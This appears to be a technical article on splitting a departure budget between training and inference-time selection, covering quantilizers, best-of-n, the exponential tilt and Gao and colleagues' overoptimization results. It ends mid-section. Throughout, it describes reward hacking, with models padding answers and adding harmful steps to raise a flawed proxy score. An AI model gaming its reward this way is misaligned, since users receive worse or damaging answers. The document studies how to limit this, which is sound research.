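# Dividing a fixed optimization budget between training and inference-time selection

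## The human base, the imperfect score and the departure budget

Many AI systems, including language models, begin as imitators. A developer collects examples of people doing a task, trains a model to produce what those people would have produced, and then optimizes for outputs that score well on some measure of quality. The developer can optimize the examples before the model learns from them, the model's weights through further training, or the finished model's outputs by generating several and keeping a good one. Each of these moves the system away from the original imitator. A designer who wants to limit the total movement therefore has to decide how much to allow in training and how much at inference, when the finished model answers real requests.

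### A safe imitator and a flawed score

A policy is a rule that gives every possible output a probability. The base policy is the imitator's policy, and the designer measures all departure from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made their base policies by training language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series on human-written demonstrations.

A model that imitates human demonstrations is fairly safe because the people who wrote them seldom did anything terrible, so it seldom does either, even in ways that nobody thought to prohibit in writing. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that anything a teacher leaves out of the explicit instructions is shown in the demonstrations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random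 pick is very likely fine. But a perfect imitator is, on average, only as good as the people it imitates.

To do better, the designer needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones without asking a person each time. The usual tool is a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. It then gives any output a number, called the proxy score, which is meant to measure the output's true quality.

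Suppose a customer asks an internet provider's help desk how to reset a router. The base policy has learned from transcripts of human agents, in which longer answers were usually more complete. The reward model has learned this pattern, so it scores long answers highly. Optimizing for a higher score at first turns curt replies into complete ones. Past some point, it adds padding and invented steps. Overoptimization is this later stage, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an illustration, and some of their optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

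Measuring the effect is expensive if people have to judge every output, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimized against a proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. They concede that this design captures the difference between the proxy and the labels but misses any difference between the labels and what people really want.

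More recent evidence does not need the stand-in, because it comes from school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew increasing numbers of answers from each of three language models and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. As the number of draws grew, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined.

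Quality might level off under heavy optimization rather than fall. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, under which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Gao and colleagues reason that if a proxy score were just true quality plus well-behaved random noise, more optimization would always raise quality, though by less than the score suggested. Their quality curves turned downwards, so noise of that kind cannot be the whole explanation. They mostly blame outputs moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained, like the router answers that grew longer than any in the transcripts.

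### Measuring the departure

The designer rarely knows the true quality of a new policy, but can often calculate how far it has moved from the base. The two relevant measures both start from the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), which is the probability of an output y under the new policy divided by its probability under the base. A ratio of 2 means that the output has become twice as likely.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs:

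KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero only when the two policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy can produce an output that the base never would. It is averaged over the new policy's outputs; averaging over the base's outputs would give a different number.

The maximum ratio is the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y) over all outputs y. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* compares strategies by their maximum ratio.

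Three possible answers to the router question are enough to compute both by hand. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete | 0.48 | 2 | 3 |
| Padded, with a step that wipes the customer's settings | 0.02 | 3 | −10 |

The base has an average proxy score of 1.52 and an average true quality of 1.74. Suppose that some optimization produces policy A, which gives the three answers probabilities of 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03. The ratios are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the maximum ratio is 1.5. The KL divergence is

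0.25 · ln 0.5 + 0.72 · ln 1.5 + 0.03 · ln 1.5 = −0.1733 + 0.2919 + 0.0122 = 0.1308 nats.

Policy B instead has probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Its ratios are 0.9, 0.9375 and 5, so the maximum ratio is 5. Its KL divergence is

0.45 · ln 0.9 + 0.45 · ln 0.9375 + 0.10 · ln 5 = −0.0474 − 0.0290 + 0.1609 = 0.0845 nats.

B is closer to the base than A is by KL divergence, but more than three times as far away by maximum ratio. Both policies beat the base on the proxy score, but average true quality rises to 2.11 under A and drops to 0.80 under B. It drops under B because B makes one rare and harmful answer five times as likely. This change adds little to the KL divergence, which is an average over outputs, because the answer is rare.

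A cap on the maximum ratio also caps the KL divergence. The KL divergence is an average of the log ratio, and an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the KL divergence is never more than the logarithm of the maximum ratio. A cap of 5, for example, limits the KL divergence to ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. A cap on KL divergence gives no comparable limit on how much likelier a rare output can become.

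A departure budget is a cap on total departure from the base policy, stated in either measure. Gao and colleagues already treat KL divergence as "a resource to be spent", but they found that sampling and reinforcement learning use it at very different rates.

### The quantilizer

The idea of starting from human behaviour and optimizing only so far comes from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that she wanted an agent that could tolerate an incomplete goal. Theorists commonly model an ideal agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility, a number for how good the action's results are expected to be. If told to make money on the stock market, such an agent has no reason to avoid causing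 a crash unless its utility function accounts for crashes.

A quantilizer ranks the outputs of the base policy by score, keeps the top fraction q, measured by base probability, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. With q at 0.1, it acts at random from the best tenth of what the base would have done. Taylor suggested a base that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

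In the router example, different values of q give these results:

| q | Brief | Complete | Padded | Maximum ratio | KL (nats) | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.04 | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.87 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 3.91 | 3.00 | −10 |

In the third row, the padded answer takes up 0.02 of the top 0.10, so it gets a fifth of the new probability and the complete answer gets the rest. The whole table is a small example of overoptimization, since the proxy score rises with each row while true quality peaks at q = 0.5 and then falls sharply.

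The rule is attractive because, as Carey states, a q-quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, so choosing q directly sets the maximum ratio between the two probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base, and as q shrinks towards zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the base could have produced. Taylor proved that no other policy under the same cap achieves a higher average score. The highest average comes from raising the probability of the highest-scoring actions to the cap, working down the ranking until no probability is left, and giving all other actions zero, which is what a quantilizer does. The same cap also bounds the expected harm.

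MIRI presents the rule as a precise version of "satisficing", which means settling for a good enough result. A familiar objection is that a satisficing agent might still build a maximizer, since a maximizer is a very effective way to reach any threshold. A quantilizer largely avoids this problem if people in the base distribution would hardly ever hand the job to a maximizer. The outcome therefore depends on the base distribution, as MIRI acknowledges in its announcement. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

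*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, makes a blunter criticism. It argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model exactly to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it uses a lot of computation for the benefit it brings. The router table only partly supports the first claim. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.5 doubles the chance of the harmful answer, from 2% to 4%, but average quality still rises because the complete answer was already common in the base, though not common enough. *when to use quantilization* identifies this as the favourable case, where some actions are fairly common and substantially better than average. Where no such actions exist, it recommends plain imitation.

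### Three places to spend the budget

A quantilizer is a target distribution, and there is more than one way to approach it or something like it. One yardstick can cover all of them because, as *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) points out, picking among a model's outputs is equivalent to transforming the model into a new policy and drawing once from that. The designer can spend the budget in these places:

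- On the demonstrations, outcome filtering keeps only the fraction f whose results scored well and trains the imitator on those, which is how Carey built quantilizers in practice.
- On the weights, fine-tuning trains the base policy further to earn a high proxy score, usually minus a penalty for KL divergence, and its ideal result is the exponential tilt, in which each base probability is multiplied by the exponential of the score (divided by the strength of the penalty) and rescaled so that the total is one.
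- On the outputs, best-of-n draws n outputs from the model, scores them and returns the highest scorer.

The last two overlap. Distillation trains a model to produce in one sample what selection produced from many, so a change in weights replaces the extra sampling at inference. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes several methods of this kind. It also states that selection at inference assumes the base model already gives good outputs a non-negligible probability. This assumption is needed because best-of-n can only return an answer that the model samples.

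Given a base policy, a reward model and a departure budget, the designer chooses the fraction f, the strength of the fine-tuning and the number n to make true quality as high as possible while keeping the finished system within the budget. Setting f = 1, skipping fine-tuning or setting n = 1 leaves out the corresponding stage. The problem is difficult because the designer wants true quality but optimizes the proxy score. The ranking of methods can also change with how quality is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that earlier theory judged best-of-n suboptimal by average true reward. They show that, under mild conditions, a properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate, which is how often its answer beats a rival's in a head-to-head comparison.

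Two allocations can reach similar quality under the same cap and still differ in ways a designer cares about. Four criteria separate them.

The first is compute. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes inference-time methods as a lightweight alternative or complement to compute-intensive reinforcement learning. They do take less compute to set up, but training is done once, whereas best-of-16 generates sixteen answers for every one it delivers, for as long as the system runs.

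Auditability is how easily someone can check what the optimization did. Best-of-n can leave a record of the candidates, their scores and the winner, while fine-tuning leaves a new set of weights. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Joshua Gans (2026) compares building preferences into training with applying them afterwards to a model's predictions, and cites transparency and ease of adjustment as advantages of applying them afterwards.

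Reversibility is how easily the designer can undo the optimization, for instance after discovering that the reward model was wrong. Setting n to 1 undoes best-of-n. Gans argues that training on preferences can erase distinctions that no later step can recover. The paper's main results concern yes-or-no predictions, so they apply to language models only by analogy, though a later part extends the framework to fine-tuning on human feedback. Gans also acknowledges that training the preference into the model can be better when the people using it cannot apply the right decision rule themselves.

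The last criterion is the strength of the guarantee, meaning what the designer can promise about the finished system without trusting the reward model. A cap on the maximum ratio gives a stronger guarantee than a cap on KL divergence because it limits every output separately, while a KL cap limits only an average. For example, policy B met a tighter KL cap than policy A while making the harmful answer five times as likely.

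## Selecting the best of several samples at inference

Best-of-n draws n independent samples from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. The designer chooses only n, which alone limits how far the returned outputs can depart from the base policy.

### The divergence of the highest rank

Departure from the base policy is easiest to calculate by replacing each output with its rank, the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. An output at rank 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base policy's outputs. If no two draws can tie, the rank of a single draw from the base policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

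Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest rank. That rank is below t only if all n draws are below t, which happens with probability tⁿ. The derivative, n·tⁿ⁻¹, is the probability density of the highest rank. Ranks under the base have a density of 1 everywhere, so n·tⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for an output at rank t. With n = 4, an output in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5), and one at the top becomes four times as likely.

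The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1)·ln t, and the average of ln t for the highest of n ranks is −1/n. This gives

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n beats a single fresh draw from the base model with probability n/(n + 1), as judged by the same scorer. This is because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh draw wins with probability only 1/(n + 1).

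| n | KL (nats) | Maximum ratio | Win rate against the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 | 98.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 60,000 | 99.998% |

The last row uses the largest n in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Going from 4 draws to 60,000 multiplies the maximum ratio by 15,000 but the KL divergence by only about 16, so a KL cap that looks strict in nats can allow a very large change in how often the top-ranked outputs appear.

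### Repeated answers and the limit of n

Researchers often treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The formula assumes that draws never tie, but a language model can produce the same answer twice in one batch.

An answer with a base probability of 0.5 takes up half of the ranking. Best-of-n makes the upper end of that half likelier than the lower end, and the formula counts this shift as divergence even though both ends are the same answer. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. However large n gets, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats.

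The error is small when every answer is rare. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a model whose most likely answer has a probability of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats at n = 64. Long text usually meets this condition, but multiple-choice answers don't. For cases in between, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the base probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. They conjecture, without proof, that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

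An upper bound is still useful to a designer with a cap, because if the value from the formula is within the cap, the true value is too.

The maximum ratio of an output's best-of-n probability to its base probability is at most n, whether or not scores tie. This is because best-of-n can only return an output it has drawn, and the chance that a particular output appears at least once in n draws is at most n times its base probability. The limit holds for any scorer, even a badly wrong reward model or one built to pick the worst answer every time. Sriraman and Block use the same limit to bound the damage from a faulty reward model.

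The three invented router answers from the previous section show both limits. Their base probabilities were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and the padded answer, which was the harmful one, scored highest.

| n | Brief | Complete | Padded | Maximum ratio | KL (nats) | KL by formula | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 1.98 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.79 | 1.99 |
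| 4 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 3.88 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 36.3 | 2.45 | 3.17 | 2.73 | −6.43 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.5 also has a maximum ratio of 2, and it did better than best-of-2 on both the proxy score (2.04) and true quality (2.48). Taylor proved that no policy under the same ratio cap beats a quantilizer on the proxy score, so it had to do at least as well there. But it used 0.69 nats of KL divergence, about five times as much as best-of-2. Which rule makes better use of the budget therefore depends on whether the designer sets the budget as a maximum ratio or as a KL divergence.

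### Win rate for a given divergence

If the budget is a KL cap, best-of-n is close to the best possible rule. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) observe in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n and KL-penalized fine-tuning both reweight the base policy by an increasing function of the score. Fine-tuning uses the exponential of the score, which makes it an exponential tilt, while best-of-n uses n·tⁿ⁻¹, where t is the rank. They show that the policy with the highest win rate against the base at each level of KL divergence is an exponential tilt that uses the rank in place of the score.

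At every n, the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of the highest rate possible for a policy with the same divergence. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the divergence is 0.19 nats. Best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons there, while the best possible policy would win about 67.6% by the paper's formulas.

Gui and colleagues chose win rate over average score because a reward model learns from choices between pairs of answers. These choices show which answer people prefer but not by how much, so the size of a difference in scores means little. Gui and colleagues also consider it an advantage that best-of-n controls KL divergence only indirectly, through n. Fine-tuning with an explicit KL penalty requires estimating the divergence, and the optimizer can exploit errors in that estimate. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, two common methods of fine-tuning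 on preference pairs needed nearly double the average response length to match the win rate of their own method, which trains a model to imitate best-of-n. The estimated KL divergence did not capture these changes in length well.

The near-optimality result assumes that the same reward model is used to select samples and to measure their quality. It therefore shows only that best-of-n is an efficient way to get answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to padded answers, best-of-n will efficiently produce padded answers.

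### Adjusting the pressure

Best-of-n gives the designer only coarse control. The number of samples can go from 1 to 2 but not to 1.5, and the system always picks the highest-scoring sample, even when its lead is tiny or implausibly large. Two variants soften these limits.

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If a batch for the router question contains one brief answer, two complete ones and one padded one, with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, ordinary best-of-n always returns the padded answer, while soft best-of-n with λ = 1 returns it 53% of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method is the same as sampling from the base at λ = 0 and approaches best-of-n as λ grows. The paper's theory and experiments both indicate that smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially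 when the reward model is poor. The maximum ratio still cannot exceed n, since the system still picks from n draws.

This adds a second parameter to tune. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one to guarantee at least one candidate, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Since μ can be any positive number, the designer can adjust the strength of selection continuously.

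In the idealized case without ties, an output at rank t is (μt + 1)·exp(μ(t − 1)) times as likely as under the base model. This ratio peaks at the top rank, t = 1, where it equals μ + 1, which is also the average number of draws. With μ = 3, or four draws on average, the formulas of Khalaf and colleagues give a KL divergence of 0.49 nats and a win rate of 77%, compared with 0.64 nats and 80% for best-of-4.

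Best-of-Poisson is useful mainly because it closely approximates the exponential tilt. Sampling from the exact tilt is impractical for a language model because it requires summing over every possible continuation of the text. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two on average proxy score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model was at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilt's. This assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model, which a designer can approximate by replacing scores with ranks. A designer could use Best-of-Poisson to see roughly what different strengths of KL penalty would produce without fine-tuning a new model for each.

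Neither variant makes the reward model more accurate, so the designer still has to decide how much optimization pressure to apply. Khalaf and colleagues made this easier by proving that, under their assumptions, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction as n or μ rises or changes direction exactly once, so there is at most one peak to find. Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that peak using outputs for which both the proxy score and the true quality are known. Someone therefore has to measure true quality on at least a sample of outputs, and the sample has to represent the requests the system will face.

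### The dispute over optimality

Theorists disagree about whether a well-tuned best-of-n is as good as selection can get. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that in general it isn't. They imagine a better policy that the designer would like to match, and ask how far short of its average true quality a selection method falls. Two quantities determine the answer:

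- The error of the reward model, ε, is the square root of the average squared gap between proxy score and true quality, taken over the base policy's outputs.
- The coverage, C, is the average ratio of the better policy's probabilities to the base's, taken over the better policy's outputs. A low value means that the base already produces the good outputs fairly often.

They proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than ε·√C, however many samples it draws. Their bound for best-of-n has two parts. One is proportional to C/n and shrinks as n grows, because a bigger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The other is ε·√n, which grows because a bigger batch is also more likely to contain a bad answer with a mistakenly high score. Even with the best n, the shortfall can be as large as roughly ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.001, that is 0.01, or ten times ε, ignoring constants and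 the effect of coverage.

Raising n produces better candidates but also weakens the only safeguard against the reward model's mistakes. A tuned best-of-n still does about as well as any method can when the better policy's maximum probability ratio to the base policy is small. Huang and colleagues expect this maximum to be much larger than the average ratio in most cases.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses one batch of samples to compute a cutoff score. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first one accepted. A separate setting, β, controls how cautious the rule is, and drawing more samples only makes the result more precise.

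An output's weight rises linearly with its score under this rule, but exponentially under an exponential tilt. The difference matters when one score is badly wrong. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gave the padded router answer a score of 10 instead of 3. An exponential tilt with a penalty strength of 1 would return the padded answer 99% of the time. The linear rule with β = 1 would return it 19% of the time, still far above the base's 2%, but the complete answer would remain the most common.

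Huang and colleagues tested their rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As they drew more samples, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy with their rule did not show the same decline.

Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026. They accept the theorem but object to how it measures success. Doubling every proxy score would change the squared error the theorem uses, but not best-of-n's choices. They instead measure the reward model's error by how often it puts two base outputs in the wrong order. Using this measure, they show that a tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, and that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule. They add that in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated InferenceTimePessimism, either in accuracy or in the number of samples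 needed.

Block is an author of both papers, and their theorems are compatible, but the papers disagree about what the designer should care about. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds rely on outputs that are rare under the base but have a large effect on average reward. Such outputs barely affect win rate, because a disastrous answer loses a comparison just as a slightly worse one does. In the router example, changing the true quality of the padded answer from −10 to −1,000 would leave every win rate the same but lower the average true quality of best-of-4 from 1.87 to about −75. Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot whose worst answers are only annoying. For a designer who adopted a departure budget out of fear of rare harms, average quality and the less favourable results for best-of-n are more relevant.

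Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n still overoptimizes when n is too large. To prevent this, they draw n outputs, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of those at random. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they reached it from a different starting point. With 64 draws and M = 4, the system picks at random from the top 16. No output can become more than 4 times as likely, the same limit as for best-of-4, but the win rate is about 87% instead of 80%. However, the system must generate sixteen times as many candidates, and the KL divergence can be up to 1.39 nats. They still expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method when a designer can tune n and does not need performance to hold up as n grows.

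### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

All of these rules treat a high score the same way, regardless of which answer received it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) introduces a method, called caution, meant to identify which high scores deserve less trust. It trains a small network on typical answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts less accurately for answers unlike those it trained on, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. At inference, the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the proxy score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

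They tested caution on a language model with 3 billion parameters, drawing up to n = 512 answers per problem. The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
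| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (a different domain) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty raised the peak on all three tests and greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the later decline on GSM8K. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength.

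On the two tests unlike the training data (right-hand column), however, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and returned the most typical-looking answer. Here the reward model did more harm than good, and the benefit came from staying close to familiar outputs. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. On one problem Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom of the ranking. On another, the penalty lifted a short, correct answer in the required format from near the bottom to first place. The experiments cover one small language model, mostly one reward model, and problems with checkable answers, so they don't show how well caution works for advice or conversation.

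Caution is still a way of choosing among n draws, so the n-fold limit on the maximum ratio applies to it too.

### Scoring before acting

Every method described here requires the system to score its candidates before acting on any of them. Huang and colleagues build this requirement into their formal framework, where an algorithm can only sample outputs and look up their probabilities and scores. A reward model can score candidates before the system acts because its only inputs are the text of the request and the answer.

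Selection at inference can't directly use a score based on real outcomes. A help desk might prefer to judge an answer by whether the customer's router is working an hour later, but that is known only after the customer has followed the instructions. The customer can't follow sixteen sets of instructions from the same starting point and keep the best result. To select on outcomes, the system needs a simulator that can predict each candidate's result without carrying it out.

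The difficulty of simulating outcomes depends on the task. A program can be run against its tests in an isolated environment, which is often close to the conditions it will run in. For a large stock trade, the simulator would have to predict how other traders will react, and will sometimes be wrong. Best-of-n would then favour trades whose results the simulator overestimates, causing overoptimization just as a reward model's errors do. Recorded demonstrations avoid this problem because their outcomes have already happened.

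## Fine-tuning against a reward model, and why it used more divergence than sampling

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that a single sample tends to score well. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n sampling in 2022, RL needed far more KL divergence for the same gain in proxy score, although in theory it should use a KL budget about as efficiently.

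### The exponential tilt

Developers usually add a penalty for leaving the base policy π₀. They look for the policy π that maximizes

average proxy score under π − β · KL(π, π₀)

The penalty strength β is the number of score points subtracted for each nat of divergence. With β = 2, an extra nat improves the penalized objective only if it raises the average score by more than two points.

The best possible policy under this objective is the exponential tilt,

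π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the proxy score of output y. Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. To check that the tilt is best, solve this equation for the score, which gives r(y) = β · ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z, and put the result into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

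The first part is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second part is zero when π is the tilt and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. Chen, Razin and colleagues use this form in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) to describe RL as reducing the model's divergence from the tilt.

The tilt therefore has the highest average proxy score of any policy with the same KL divergence from the base. A policy with equal divergence and a higher score would have the same penalty and so a higher objective value, which is impossible because the tilt maximizes the objective.

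For the three invented router answers, whose proxy scores were 1, 2 and 3, the tilt gives these results:

| β | Brief | Complete | Padded | Maximum ratio | KL (nats) | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 3.8 | 0.15 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 10.6 | 0.59 | 2.12 | 0.04 |

With β at about 1.07, the tilt has the same KL divergence as best-of-2, 0.13 nats. Its average proxy score is slightly higher, as the theory requires, at 1.80 against 1.79. Its true quality is much lower, at 1.55 against 1.99, because it returns the padded answer 7% of the time, compared with 4% for best-of-2. The tilt gives the largest boost to the answer with the highest proxy score, which here is the padded answer, whose score is mistaken.

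For small departures from the base policy, the largest possible gain in average proxy score is about σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of scores under the base policy and KL is the divergence in nats. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the divergence, even for an ideal optimizer. In the router example σ is 0.54, and at β = 2 the formula gives a gain of 0.147, compared with an actual gain of 0.149.

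### What PPO does in practice

Since sampling from the exact tilt is impractical for a language model, developers train towards it in small steps. The best-known algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Gao and colleagues used. In each round, the current model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. PPO then changes the weights to make answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how far the policy can move in one round.

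According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word) and add the reward model's score once, at the end of the answer. The penalty for a token uses its log ratio, which is the difference between its log-probabilities under the new model and the base model. The log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the answer becomes 2.7 times as likely.

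Fine-tuning has no counterpart to the best-of-n formula for divergence. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) notes that computing the KL divergence exactly is intractable in most cases, so the designer has to estimate it from samples. It also describes the extra infrastructure RL needs to hold the model in training, the copy that generates samples, the reference model and the reward model in memory together.

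The penalty is also optional, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective contains no reference to the base model. The ideal model would then give its highest-scoring answer every time. If that answer had 200 tokens and the base model assigned them an average probability of one half per token, the divergence would be 200 · ln 2, or about 139 nats. Without the penalty, a model stays near its base only because the training steps are small and someone stops the run.

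### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their RL runs except those that tested the penalty itself. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward model, which stood in for human judges, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the better answer. They trained the smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 as a test set. They then optimized against each proxy with both PPO and best-of-n.

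They looked for a formula that would predict the gold score from the divergence. They measured distance as d = √KL, which fits the square-root rule above, and shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero. These two curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- RL: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to the base policy's level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to the base policy's level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the RL formula probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

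A curve chosen to fit existing data may fail on new data, so the researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it on larger n. They ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. They also extrapolated the RL curve from low divergences to higher ones, but they had already seen data at those higher divergences when they chose its formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score under either method.

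Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so optimization against them could go further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is only weak evidence that a KL cap chosen for one model would also suit a larger one, because only two policy sizes were compared.

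The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model's scores are therefore unreliable for riddles, and the experiment measures how well a proxy tracks those scores.

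### RL compared with best-of-n

RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to reach the point where the gold score began to fall.

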